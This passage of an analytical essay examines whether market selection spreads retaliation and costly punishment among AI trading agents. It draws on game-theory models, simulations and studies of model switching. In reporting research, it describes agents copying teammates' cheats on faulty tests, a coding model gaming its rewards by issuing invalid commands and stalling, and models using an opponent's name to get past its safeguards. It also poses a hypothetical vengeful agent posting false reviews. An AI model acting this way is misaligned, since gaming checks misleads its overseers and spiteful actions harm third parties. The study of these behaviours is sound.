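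Errors also hurt some retaliators more than others. Under the simple prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cooperative strategies earned 2.99 points against each other without errors but 2.07 with them, less than the 2.25 that tit-for-tat averages in the long run when players make mistakes. GPT-4o's cooperative strategies still earned 2.62 with errors, presumably because they were more forgiving. When Claude wrote its strategies for a real-world situation, they earned 2.51 with errors.

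Whether aggression was advantageous also depended on the model. In a large market whose other agents are split evenly between cooperative and neutral, the payoffs under the simple prompt imply that aggression is advantageous once about 76% of agents are aggressive if GPT-4o wrote the strategies, and about 93% if Claude did. Vallinder and Hughes also found, in the experiment described at the start, that the outcome of selection depended on the model. Claude often refused to write an aggressive strategy for a situation in which academic scientists could hide findings from a colleague, but stopped refusing when Willis and colleagues moved the situation to commercial engineering. Its developer's training therefore limited the strategies available for selection, but only under some descriptions of the same game.

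All these models are now old, and the thresholds will differ for current ones. The larger limitation is that almost every agent in the simulations either cheated or retaliated. No type always cooperated, no type left, and no agent could use costly punishment. The results show that retaliators usually beat agents that cheat unprovoked, which all sides of the dispute accept, but not whether they would beat agents that protect themselves in other ways.

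### What users can see

A simulation copies agents according to their exact payoffs, but real users have to judge by what they see. After the trading in Project Deal, Anthropic showed the employees their results from all four markets, without saying which models had represented them, and asked them to rank the results. Opus had represented twenty-eight of them in one mixed market and Haiku had represented them in the other. Seventeen ranked their Opus result higher and eleven ranked their Haiku result higher. If they had chosen at random, Opus would have done at least this well about 17% of the time.

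The employees didn't think the weaker model had got them unfair deals either. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant balanced and each end meant unfair to one side, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06.

If all 28 had kept the agent behind the result they preferred, the share using Opus would have risen from half to 61%. That is weak selection in the right direction, even though these people had far more information than an ordinary user, who never sees what another agent would have got for the same goods. Some of the eleven may also have had good reasons for their choice, because they were ranking whole bundles of purchases and sales, and a person might sensibly prefer the bundle with the thing they wanted to the one with better prices.

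Small differences are also hard to detect in a few deals. If deal results have a standard deviation of $15, a user would need about 560 deals with each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a $2.50 difference by the usual statistical standard. The average employee made about five deals in the market that counted. A company with thousands of suppliers could make the comparison, so selection for higher earnings should work better among large buyers than among people selling bicycles.

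Some results that users see would make toughness look more profitable than it is. A firm that reviews only its completed deals will prefer the dominant agent in the invented example above, which gets 55 units per deal to the warm agent's 45, because the comparison leaves out failed negotiations. A firm that checks whether its agent beat the counterparty will prefer GPT-4o's aggressive strategies, which outscored their opponents but earned less than cooperative ones would have. An employee who looked at sale prices in Project Deal would have seen aggressive sellers getting $6 more, and might have copied their instructions even though higher asking prices accounted for the difference.

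People may also want tough agents before seeing any results. According to Walsh, many entrants in the MIT competition assumed that a ruthless agent would do best. They could test that assumption in practice rounds, but most buyers of trading agents can't test it as easily. Tough agents could therefore become common for a while even if they earn less, especially among users who trade too rarely to notice.

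Costly punishment has the opposite problem, because its costs are easier to see than its benefits. The retailer's accounts will show the $2,000 that its agent spent on a complaint, but not the surcharges that other suppliers decided not to impose after hearing about it. Cheating may also be too rare for users to compare how agents respond to it. If one counterparty in 100 cheats and a firm deals with 20 of them, it has an 82% chance of meeting no cheats. An agent that pays every surcharge would then have the same record as one that contests them all.

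Buyers might still choose punishing agents for reasons other than profit. People in ultimatum games often turn down money to punish a low offer, and a purchasing manager who discovers a surcharge may want a complaint filed whether or not it saves money. Retaliation could then spread because users want to punish too. This is speculation, but if it is right, the link between retaliation and earnings matters much less than the arguments for punishment and for self-protection both assume.

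### Testing the demand for retaliation

Neither the MIT competition nor Anthropic's two markets let users choose between an agent that punishes cheats and one that walks away from them. ContractSim and the simulations by Willis and colleagues had cheats but no users, and ContractSim also gave agents no way to carry out costly punishment.

An experiment could fill these gaps without much new infrastructure. Researchers could give a few hundred people the same model with one of three sets of instructions: pay disputed charges, stop dealing with anyone who adds one, or spend money on a complaint that costs the offender even more. Some counterparties would try a small overcharge and repeat it only if it worked. In half of the markets, counterparties could look up how an agent had responded to earlier overcharges. After some weeks of trading, participants would choose which instructions to use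 next, based only on what an ordinary user would see.

If the case for punishment is right, agents that complain will earn the most where counterparties can look up their records, and participants will switch to them. If self-protection is enough, agents that leave should earn at least as much as those that complain in both kinds of market. If participants switched to the complaining agents even where those agents earned less, that would show a demand for punishment itself. To test how much developers and employers can restrain that demand, the researchers could tell some participants that their firm's name will appear on every complaint and that the firm must compensate any supplier its agent wrongly accuses.

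## Can the other side tell that an agent will retaliate?

A threat to punish deters only those who know about it. In the ultimatum game, the proposer offers the stubborn agent 40 units because it knows the agent will reject anything less. If the proposer can't tell the stubborn agent from one that accepts everything, the stubborn agent gets the same offers as other agents and loses money each time it rejects one.

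### Selection when preferences are hidden

Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya proved a general version of this point in 2007. They used the indirect evolutionary approach, in which preferences spread according to the material payoffs they bring. In their model, players from a large population meet at random in pairs and can have any preferences about the outcome of their game.

If players can see each other's preferences, an outcome can last only if it is efficient, meaning that no other outcome would give everyone a higher material payoff. If they can't, it must instead be a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player could raise its material payoff by changing only its own behaviour. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the first condition points to mutual cooperation and the second to mutual defection.

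The second result holds because when nobody can see a player's preferences, others treat that player like everyone else. The player can then gain only through its own choices, and no choices earn more than those of a player who simply maximises material payoff. The result still allows vengeful preferences that don't change behaviour. A vengeful agent does no worse than an accepting one while nobody makes low offers, so vengefulness can survive in a market that is already fair, but it can't survive if it keeps costing the agent money.

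In Huck and Oechssler's model, vengeful players spread even though nobody can recognise them, but only in small groups, where their rejections noticeably hurt the players they are compared with. The apparent conflict with Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya arises because they assume a population so large that this effect disappears.

The proposers in Huck and Oechssler's model also know how many members of their group are vengeful. The two economists call this a demanding assumption, though they suspect it would be enough for players to learn of changes one period late. A marketplace could provide similar information by publishing the share of low offers that agents refused last month. But if that persuaded sellers to make better offers, agents that never refuse would get the better offers too.

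Experiments with people also suggest that recognition matters. In *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021) compared several evolutionary models with people's behaviour in the laboratory. In some models, rejecting an offer never benefits the responder, and rejections persist only because random variation keeps producing responders who reject. These models predict that minimum demands close to zero will be the most common and that higher ones will be progressively rarer, but experiments don't find this pattern. Akdeniz and van Veelen conclude that an explanation must include some way for responders to benefit from rejecting offers. In a 2000 model by Nowak and colleagues, they can benefit because proposers can sometimes find out how little a responder will accept.

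### How often a counterparty must recognise a punisher

In most markets, counterparties will recognise an agent's type some of the time. Suppose a counterparty proposes how to divide 100 units with one of two kinds of agent. The punisher rejects any offer below 40, and the accepter takes any positive offer. With probability q, the counterparty recognises the agent's type and offers the least that agent will accept, which is 40 for the punisher and 1 for the accepter. Otherwise, it makes a customary offer of 30.

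The punisher gets 40 units when the counterparty recognises it, which happens with probability q, and nothing otherwise, so it averages 40q. The accepter averages q + 30(1 − q). Punishing therefore earns more than accepting only if q is above about 0.43.

If the customary offer is 1, the accepter gets 1 unit either way, and punishing pays if 40q is more than 1. The threshold falls to 0.025, or one encounter in 40. The punisher now gives up only 1 unit when a counterparty fails to recognise it, where before it gave up 30. For any customary offer c below 40, the threshold is c/(39 + c):

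| Customary offer | Punishing pays if q is above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 |
| 10 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.34 |
| 30 | 0.43 |
| 39 | 0.50 |

Punishment is therefore most easily profitable where counterparties make low offers to unfamiliar agents. A custom of offering 30 might come from years of trading with people, who often reject low offers, but it makes little sense against these two agents, because the punisher rejects 30 and the accepter would take 1. A counterparty that can't tell them apart keeps 99 units from each accepter if it offers 1, and 60 from every agent if it offers 40. It does better by offering 1 as long as punishers make up less than about 39% of agents. If counterparties learn this, the customary offer will fall, and punishers won't need to be recognised as often for punishment to be profitable. This is a good argument that markets will favour punishment.

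But unless recognition is very reliable, selection should favour agents that refuse anything worse than the going rate over agents that demand more. When the customary offer is 30, an agent that rejects only lower offers earns 30 whether or not the counterparty recognises it. That is more than the accepter earns whenever q is above zero. An agent that holds out for 40 earns more than 30 on average only if q is above 0.75.

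### Certain proof and weak hints

So far the counterparty has either known the agent's type for certain or learned nothing. Often it will have only a hint, such as a stern tone. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya found that even a tiny chance of seeing the other player's preferences for certain can upset some equilibria that are stable when preferences are hidden. Pardo (2017), in *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”*, showed that an almost uninformative signal doesn't have this effect, however often players receive it. (Both results concern strict equilibria, in which a player who changes its behaviour ends up worse off.)

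The ultimatum game shows why hints and proof differ in their effects. Suppose one agent in ten is a punisher, and a hint identifies either type correctly 80% of the time. Among 100 agents, the hint correctly marks 8 as punishers and wrongly marks 18 accepters. Only 31% of the marked agents are punishers, which is below the 39% needed to justify a higher offer, so the counterparty does better to ignore the hint and offer everyone 1 unit. The hint would have to be right a little over 85% of the time to change any offers. Yet if the customary offer is 1, certain proof makes punishing profitable even if only one counterparty in 30 sees it. A punisher would therefore gain more from a document that a few suppliers check than from a threatening manner that they all notice.

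### Model names and public records

AI agents could be easier to recognise than human negotiators. Thousands of them may run on the same model, so a supplier that has dealt with one has some idea of what to expect from the rest. In ContractSim, when a customer never paid, GPT-5.6 Sol stopped supplying it sooner than Claude Opus 5 did. A business that knew which model it was dealing with could use that information.

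Models find it hard to identify another model when they aren't told its name. Choi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind*, showed models a single answer written by another model and asked which family of models had produced it. Many identified their own family more than 90% of the time. With other families, they were right 33.8% of the time about models released before their own training data ended and 14.9% of the time about newer ones. Better reasoning helped a little. The tested models are now old, but a new release will always be less familiar to agents trained before it.

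If an agent discloses its model's name, counterparties can adapt to it in ways that help or harm the agent. In one of Choi and colleagues' tests, models that knew which weaker model they were helping wrote better explanations, which raised the weaker model's accuracy on maths problems by up to 10%. In another, knowing the other model's name helped some models get past its safeguards. A cheat who knew which model a retailer's agent used could similarly choose the trick most likely to work on it.

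A supplier can judge whether an agent will retaliate better from a record of its past conduct than from its model name, because a user's instructions can change how the same model responds to cheating. Costly punishment is easier for other suppliers to see than leaving is. If the retailer's agent quietly moves an order, they may never hear of it, while a complaint to the marketplace is public. The $2,000 complaint pays for itself if it deters one other supplier from adding a $5,000 surcharge. In a small trade where the same firms meet every week, a supplier that the agent has punished once knows what to expect next time, even without a public record.

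### Instructions that the other side can read

The most direct way to make an agent predictable is to let the other side read its instructions. Moshe Tennenholtz analysed this idea in 2004 as "program equilibrium". Each player submits a computer program that can read the other's program before choosing a move. If both players in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma submit "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, otherwise defect", they both cooperate and get 3 points. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the first player gets at most 1 point, so neither has a reason to change. The threat works because the other side can read it and the player can't withdraw it once play begins.

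This program also defects against one that behaves the same way but is worded differently. Language models can avoid this problem because they can judge what a text means. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) wrote nine strategies in plain English for a game in which one player either splits a sum with the other or keeps it all. Claude Opus 4.6 read both players' strategies and decided whether the player with the money would split it. The strategy that shared only with those that would share with it came first. The one that always kept everything came last, because only the unconditionally generous strategy shared with it.

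In this game, it mattered a great deal that others could recognise a cooperative strategy. With 60 units at stake and diminishing returns to money, receiving a share was worth about five times what giving one cost. A cooperative strategy that others mistook for a selfish one could therefore lose far more than it would by sharing with the wrong player. But honest agents had an easier time in Glass's game than they would in a market, because the displayed text always determined the decision, so nobody could bluff. Refusing to share also earned a player more in that round, so the refusals weren't costly punishment.

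Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well models understand strategies written as code. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, read 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and predicted with 88% accuracy whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. Newer models can presumably do better. But tit-for-tat and a program that never retaliates both cooperate with such a partner, so the test doesn't show whether a model can tell them apart.

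In a second experiment, agents played ten matches, writing a new program for each after reading the code their opponent had used in the previous one. Some agents were told to deceive where it would help, and only those agents put feints in their code. They didn't score much more than their opponents. Even so, an agent that has read another agent's old instructions can't be sure they are still in use.

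Firms may not want to show their instructions. If the retailer's instructions include the highest price it will pay, a supplier that reads them will ask for that price. The retailer could publish only the rule about complaints, but the supplier would then have to trust that nothing in the unpublished part cancels it.

### Bluffing and unseen changes

Suppose an agent talks like a punisher but accepts any offer. If the counterparty believes it with probability q and offers 40 units, and otherwise makes the customary offer of 30, this bluffer averages 40q + 30(1 − q) units. A real punisher averages only 40q because it rejects offers of 30, so unless q is 1, bluffers should spread at the punishers' expense. They can become quite common before counterparties stop believing them, since offering 40 to every agent that talks this way is worthwhile as long as at least 39% of them mean it. If the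 share falls below 39%, real punishers stop getting offers of 40 too.

A counterparty can expose a bluffer with a small overcharge, but a firm can still earn a reputation by retaliating and then stop. If the retailer deletes the instruction to file complaints, it saves $2,000 each time a supplier cheats, and suppliers that rely on its old record will go on treating it well until they notice. Adding the instruction in secret is less attractive, because the retailer pays for complaints from the first month but deters nobody until its record changes. Both effects favour agents that look more willing to punish than they are.

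A marketplace could limit false threats of retaliation by holding each agent's instructions and confirming to counterparties that its published rule is still in force. Without such a check, companies that make agents that retaliate would have to persuade buyers to pay for a threat that other agents can copy for free.

### Knowing without acting on it

Being recognised helps a punisher only if the counterparty changes its offer. If a seller recognises 80% of punishers but raises its offer to only half of those it recognises, punishers get the better offer 40% of the time. That is below the 43% they need when the customary offer is 30.

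Language models seem to have trouble with this step. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), agents negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery and warranty. In some negotiations, one agent received a ranked list of what the other cared about. The agents understood this information. By the middle of a negotiation, informed buyers' written reasoning was right about the seller's priorities more than 70% of the time. But on a scale where 0 is as bad as walking away and 1 is ideal, when only the seller had the list, the buyer's average result rose from 0.650 to 0.719 and the seller's fell from 0.446 to 0.402.

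With 100 negotiations in each condition, the seller's loss could be due to chance, but the buyer's gain probably isn't. Informed sellers gave buyers what they wanted without asking for enough in return. Making agents state, before each offer, what they would give and what they wanted back didn't make deals more efficient.

These agents learned about preferences, not threats, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about punishment. Sellers that accommodate whatever they know a buyer wants might also give in to a known punisher, but they might fail to exploit a known accepter, which would reduce the advantage of punishing. If a counterparty in the earlier example still offers 30 to an accepter it has recognised, the accepter always gets 30, and punishing earns more than accepting only if q is above 0.75. Counterparties trained to bargain harder would bring that threshold back down.

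In the second study, *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents negotiated 20 projects in a row. A deal needed four votes, and one agent's secret goal was to make every negotiation fail. After each project, the agents rated how much they trusted one another, and only these ratings carried over to the next project. By the fifth project, the honest agents gave the saboteur their lowest rating in 82.5% to 100% of assessments, depending on the model and the rating method.

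This knowledge did not help much by itself. Every project had a deal that all four honest agents could have accepted and passed without the saboteur, but agents that saw their ratings without advice on using them did not reach significantly more agreements than agents with no ratings. When agents also received explicit advice, groups running on Grok 4.1 Fast reached agreement 9 to 23 percentage points more often than groups without ratings. Sarker and colleagues then gave advised agents the ratings that unadvised agents had formed. Agreement rose by 16.5 to 30.5 percentage points in one of the two settings, so the ratings had been good enough to help, but the unadvised agents had failed to use them. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated its counterparties more accurately than Grok but gained less from the ratings.

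The ratings also penalised some honest agents for being tough. With one rating method, when Gemini voted on a proposal from an agent it distrusted, that agent was usually an honest hard bargainer, not the saboteur. A retailer whose agent punishes only cheats could similarly get a reputation for bad faith, and honest suppliers might avoid that retailer.

Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how advanced AI could cause severe suffering, expect counterparties to under-react for other reasons. They think making an AI system less spiteful would have a fairly small negative effect on the deals it is offered, because others may not know what determines the system's preferences or may have committed themselves to a way of bargaining that doesn't depend on those preferences. By the same reasoning, a more spiteful system wouldn't get much better deals. This is a forecast, mainly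 about systems more powerful than today's trading agents, and it is less convincing where suppliers can read a retailer's complaints. Where they can't, a developer could remove an agent's readiness to punish without losing its users many good offers.

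## Could selection spread retaliation faster than training?

When a developer retrains a model, every customer who uses it can get the change the same day. Commercial selection works through many separate decisions to keep, buy or copy a setup. Selection could still spread retaliation faster if users copied one another's setups daily and developers retrained once a year, so which is faster depends on how often each part of an agent changes.

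### Four layers of an agent

Instructions are the easiest part of an agent to change. The retailer can add "report every breach" to its agent's instructions in a minute, and another firm can copy the sentence just as quickly.

The surrounding software connects the model to email, product catalogues and payment systems, so it limits what the agent can do. An agent with no connection to the marketplace's complaint form can't file a complaint, even if its instructions tell it to. This software changes more slowly because somebody has to install and test each version. For a year, *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) tracked publicly reachable computers that ran open-weight models with a program called Ollama. Until September 2025, the most common version changed as new ones came out, but later, older versions predominated.

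People seem to change models readily. In a survey reported in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), 82.4% of 170 active users had more than one AI assistant. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) used account data from OpenRouter, which offers more than 400 models through one interface. About 5% of accounts that tried a model were still using it in the twelfth week, and 6% to 13% were still using any model from the same provider. Many of these users probably only wanted a quick trial, so the figures exaggerate how often committed users switch. *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, also found high turnover, but some groups of users kept using a model after newer ones came out because it had been the first to do a job they needed.

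Software built on a model switches models less readily. According to Borri and colleagues, only 35.8% of applications on OpenRouter used two or more models in the latest month of data. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, examined open-source applications whose developers had replaced a model that its provider was withdrawing. In 94% of cases, they had to edit the source code because it contained the model's name. An estimated 82% of the replacements came after the old model had shut down. Of the replacements that named a new model, only 8% switched to a different provider. A firm's trading agent is probably more like these applications than like a person trying out chatbots.

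Only someone with access to the weights can change them, which for most commercial models means the developer. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* counts 21 releases from ten major laboratories in 2023, 55 in 2024 and 84 in 2025. Kim cites trackers showing that models now last 6 to 12 months before retirement, down from 18 to 24. So even a firm that never chooses to change its model will have to do so about once a year. The new model may follow the same instruction about complaints more or less strictly than the old one.

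### Selection on instructions

The simulated markets of Pilgrim and colleagues show how fast selection can work when only instructions change. Within 25 rounds, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% where agents paid fines for wrong answers, and fell to 10% where they paid for tokens. The researchers ran each kind of market ten times, and every market with fines ended more accurate than every market with token charges.

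This took surprisingly few replacements. In the market with fines, an average of 0.74 agents went bankrupt per round, or about 18 over the whole run, fewer than the 20 agents in the market. The market that charged for tokens had about 50 replacements. In eight of its ten runs, all the agents at the end had inherited their instructions from a single founder.

Selection was also much harsher than it would be among most real users. An agent that got every sum wrong lost 400 units a round and went bankrupt in the third round. Its replacement always came from one of the five most profitable survivors. A firm, however, might keep a mediocre purchasing agent for years because nobody gets round to replacing it.

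Selection may not explain all of the rise to 94%. In the neutral version of the experiment, where Pilgrim and colleagues replaced agents at random, accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. With only ten runs this could be chance, but the model that rewrote the instructions may have tended to add advice about working carefully. A similar bias could affect retaliation. If firms ask a language model to tidy up their purchasing instructions and the model usually softens the threats, retaliation could become rarer even while it is profitable.

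Agents in this experiment also faced a relevant test every round, but a trading agent's response to cheating matters only when somebody cheats. If the retailer places one order a month and one order in 20 involves cheating, its agent will face that test about once every 20 months.

### Copying among 512 users

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 users who copy one another's setups. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote strategies for three group games, with either a "Collective" attitude that put the group first or a "Selfish" one that put the agent first. Each user had one model and one attitude. In every round, users played in groups of 4 or 64, then each compared payoffs with one other user and sometimes copied that user's model and attitude.

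In the public goods game, players decide whether to contribute to a fund that doubles the money and divides it equally among everyone. In the collective risk game, everyone benefits if at least half the group contributes. In the common pool game, players harvest a resource that regrows if enough of them hold back. The table shows outcomes after 2,000 rounds, averaged over 100 simulations. Welfare is 0% at the lowest total payoff the group could get and 100% at the highest.

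| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

The researchers think Collective users did better in small groups because some of those groups contained only Collective users by chance, and those users earned enough that others copied them. A group of 64 hardly ever contains only Collective users by chance.

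Some Collective strategies did retaliate. A typical one from Gemini for the public goods game stopped contributing after a round in which too few others had contributed, then resumed with a 50% chance each round. This resembles generous tit-for-tat, but the retaliation hits the whole group. At the end, 17% of users had Gemini with a Collective attitude when groups had 4 members, but only 2% did when groups had 64. This fits the earlier objection that defection is a poor way to punish one member of a group. The games had no costly punishment and players couldn't identify who had defected, so the result is weak evidence about a retailer dealing with one supplier.

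Willis and colleagues warn that their analysis identifies where copying leads and doesn't predict how long a real market would take to get there. They assume that users can see one another's payoffs, and they leave out brand loyalty and the cost of switching.

### From payoff advantage to calendar time

Their copying rule gives a speed in rounds, and assuming a length for each round converts it to calendar time. A user copies another with probability 1/(1 + e^(−b × gap)), where b is the strength of imitation and the gap is the other user's payoff minus the user's own. Payoffs are scaled from 0 for the lowest possible to 1 for the highest. If both users earn the same, the probability is one half.

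Let x be the share of users with a retaliating setup and d that setup's payoff advantage. In each round, x(1 − x) of all users have another setup and meet a retaliator. They copy it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−bd)). An equal number of retaliators meet someone with another setup, and they copy that with the lower probability 1/(1 + e^(bd)). Subtracting one flow from the other gives the change in the share of retaliators per round:

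x(1 − x) × tanh(bd/2)

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is almost equal to its input when the input is small, so with b at 1 and d at 0.02, the tanh term is about 0.01. Users who could copy the better setup do so 50.5% of the time, and users who could copy the worse one do so 49.5% of the time. Starting from 1%, retaliation gains only about a hundredth of a percentage point in the first round.

Retaliation takes ln(99)/tanh(bd/2) rounds to spread from 1% to 50%. When b is 1, that is about 460 rounds if d is 0.02 and about 77 if d is 0.12.

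To see what these advantages mean, take the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, where a player can earn between 0 and 50 points. Tit-for-tat's lead over unconditional cooperation is worth 0.02 on the payoff scale if a ninth of agents always defect, and 0.12 if two thirds do. Against cheats that test for weakness and then adapt, the same advantages need only 4% and 23% of agents to cheat. (The invented warm agent's lead over the dominant one, 2 units in 100, is also 0.02.)

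The next table converts the results to calendar time for the three values of b that Willis and colleagues tried.

| b | d | Rounds from 1% to 50% | Daily copying | Weekly copying | Quarterly copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.02 | 1,840 | 5 years | 35 years | 460 years |
| 0.25 | 0.12 | 306 | 10 months | 6 years | 77 years |
| 1 | 0.02 | 460 | 15 months | 9 years | 115 years |
| 1 | 0.12 | 77 | 11 weeks | 18 months | 19 years |
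| 4 | 0.02 | 115 | 16 weeks | 2 years | 29 years |
| 4 | 0.12 | 20 | 3 weeks | 5 months | 5 years |

These times depend heavily on b, which is an assumption. Willis and colleagues chose 1 as a moderate value and did not base it on user data.

Anthropic's Project Deal offers a rough check. Of the 28 employees who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus result higher. If people copied whichever result they preferred, tanh(bd/2) would be (17 − 11)/28, or about 0.21, and a setup with that advantage would grow from a 1% share to 50% in a little over 20 rounds. But that split could easily be due to chance, and ordinary users have less information to judge by.

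Daily copying is hard to believe. Under this rule, about half of all users adopt another user's setup each round, even if it is no better than their own, and firms don't replace half their purchasing agents every day. A large company seems more likely to review its agents quarterly, although a small seller might copy a tip from an online forum the same day.

The calculation also keeps d constant, but retaliation becomes less valuable as it discourages cheating. If d starts at 0.02 and shrinks in proportion to the share of agents that don't retaliate, reaching 50% takes about 560 rounds instead of 460. Going from 50% to 90% then takes about 1,020 rounds instead of 220.

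Chance variation matters too when few users have the setup. If 5 of 512 users start with a retaliating setup, b is 1 and d is 0.02, the setup has only about a one in eight chance of taking over the market. It usually dies out. With d at 0.12, its chances are slightly better than even. (Both estimates ignore users who try something new at random, which the simulation includes and which would speed up the early stages.)

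### One update for every copy

Retraining can change many agents at once, without spreading from user to user. If a developer makes its model more inclined to contest charges and puts the new weights on its servers, agents whose software requests the model by its general name will change. Agents whose software requests a fixed version won't change until the developer retires that version.

Even those agents usually switch to a new model before selection would make retaliation common. In Kim's data, the median application replaced its retired model 158 days after the provider announced the retirement. Over that time, weekly copying with b at 1 and d at 0.12 would raise retaliation from 1% to just under 4%.

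Model changes can also interrupt selection. At current model lifetimes, if retaliation took nine years to spread, the models running the agents would change 9 to 18 times in that period. A new model might refuse an instruction to retaliate that its predecessor followed, or retaliate harshly when given a mild instruction. Since most applications stay with the same provider, decisions by a few model developers could outweigh years of users copying one another.

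A vendor can spread retaliation just as fast without training, by adding a sentence about contesting breaches to the default instructions that all its customers' agents share.

### From deployment back into training

Retraining and selection are harder to separate when developers train on users' reactions. Cursor, which makes programming tools, has a model called Tab that predicts a programmer's next edit. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor trains it on records of which suggestions people accept.

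Cursor has extended the method to Composer, which carries out longer programming tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from user interactions, turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the model's weights, tests the result and deploys it if nothing has become noticeably worse. In a comparison with the previous version, programmers kept 2.28% more of Composer 1.5's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. A company with this much data can act the same day on differences too small for an ordinary user to detect.

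Composer also learned unwanted behaviour. Cursor originally left a task out of the training data if Composer issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later, it began asking questions to put off risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues caught the second problem by monitoring how often Composer made edits, and fixed both by changing the rewards.

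A vendor of trading agents could spread retaliation in the same way. Suppose it rewards its model whenever a purchasing manager approves the agent's proposal. Managers who have just discovered a surcharge may be angry enough to approve a $2,000 complaint that earns their firm nothing. Each approval would make the model slightly more likely to propose complaints for every customer, including firms that never asked for a tougher agent.

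Selection among users could also change which examples a vendor trains on. If users have copied retaliation until a tenth of agents do it, and those agents' deals are twice as likely as other deals to be among the most profitable, a vendor that trains only on the most profitable deals will get about 18% of its examples from retaliating agents. One training run could then make retaliation more common in the rest of the market.

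The new model might learn to retaliate only when its instructions call for it, since the examples would often contain those instructions. Whether it also retaliated without them would depend on the training. A vendor could also use the same data to discourage complaints, for example by giving a negative reward for those that turned out to be unjustified.

### Agents that copy what they see

Agents can also pick up behaviour from one another, without users or developers copying it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. Their instructions were not to cheat and to report any task they couldn't complete. Among agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% cheated when working alone, and 94% cheated when they could see that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat. Their weights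 and the rule against cheating were the same in both cases.

Vaid also planted a single cheat in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours. When honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round to 30% three rounds later. At that rate, it would rise from 1% to 50% in about 11 rounds, compared with 77 or 460 for users who copy with b at 1. The comparison is rough because cheating was the only way to pass the test, so an agent that saw a cheat also learned a method that worked.

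The habit of cheating often faded when agents could no longer see the cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated on a new problem, hardly more than the 32% when the first agent had seen no cheat. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Behaviour also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

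If trading agents behave similarly, an agent that reads a marketplace's public record might see that another buyer's complaint succeeded and start filing its own. This is conjecture, since breaking a rule to pass a test is different from paying to punish a supplier. But a public record would stay in view, which would remove the main reason cheating faded in Vaid's experiments. The record could also end up in training data, and Vaid leaves open whether that would make such behaviour last.

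### Faster than any training process?

The claim that selection could spread retaliation faster than any training process is false if taken literally. Cursor can retrain and redeploy a model in five hours, which is shorter than one round of copying, even if copying happens daily.

Selection could plausibly spread retaliation through a market before the model its agents use is retired, though this is a weaker claim. If the model lasts 6 to 12 months, spreading that fast requires daily copying in most of the cases above, or weekly copying with strong imitation and a large advantage. Quarterly copying is always too slow.

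Better information could make selection much faster than it is in the table. Under the copying rule, each user meets only one other per round, so even users who always copied a more profitable setup would need six or seven rounds to take it from 1% to 50% of users. A marketplace that ranked setups by earnings and let users adopt the best one with a click would remove that limit, as would software that rewrote an agent's instructions after analysing more profitable agents. Both would also make it easier to copy a setup that had earned more only by luck.

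If firms run an open-weight model themselves and nobody retrains it, selection doesn't have to happen faster than retraining. Retaliation can spread slowly through copied instructions for as long as those firms keep the model.

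## Does selection for self-protection produce a taste for punishment?

Users can see what an agent does but not why it does it. If complaints protect the retailer from surcharges, the market will reward an agent that files them, whatever its reason. At least three dispositions could produce the same complaints:

- A calculating agent files a complaint when it expects this to save its principal more than it costs.
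- A rule-bound agent files one after every breach because its instructions tell it to.
- A vengeful agent wants cheats to suffer, and will spend some of its principal's money to make them.

Rule-bound and vengeful agents both have a retributive disposition, because they punish even when punishment neither deters nor protects, but only the vengeful agent is spiteful.

In the running example, a complaint costs the retailer $2,000 and the supplier $10,000. Suppose it also deters another supplier from adding a $5,000 surcharge, and the vengeful agent values each dollar a cheat loses at 25 cents. All three agents then file it, but they part ways when conditions change:

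| After a breach | Calculating | Rule-bound | Vengeful |
|---|---|---|---|
| A complaint costs $2,000 and deters a $5,000 surcharge | Files | Files | Files |
| A complaint costs $2,000, but no supplier will ever learn of it | Doesn't file | Files | Files |
| A complaint costs $3,000, but no supplier will ever learn of it | Doesn't file | Files | Doesn't file |
| For $100, the agent could post anonymous false reviews that cost the supplier $10,000 | Doesn't post | Doesn't post | Posts |

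The false reviews are the main reason to care about motive. A rule-bound agent's instructions let us predict how it will waste money, but a vengeful agent has a reason to look for new ways to hurt people.

Calculating agents should do best where firms meet repeatedly or can look up each other's records, because they can punish when it pays and avoid the cost of pointless complaints. But the saving may be small. If one complaint in 100 is pointless, following the rule costs an extra $20 per complaint on average, which few users would notice.

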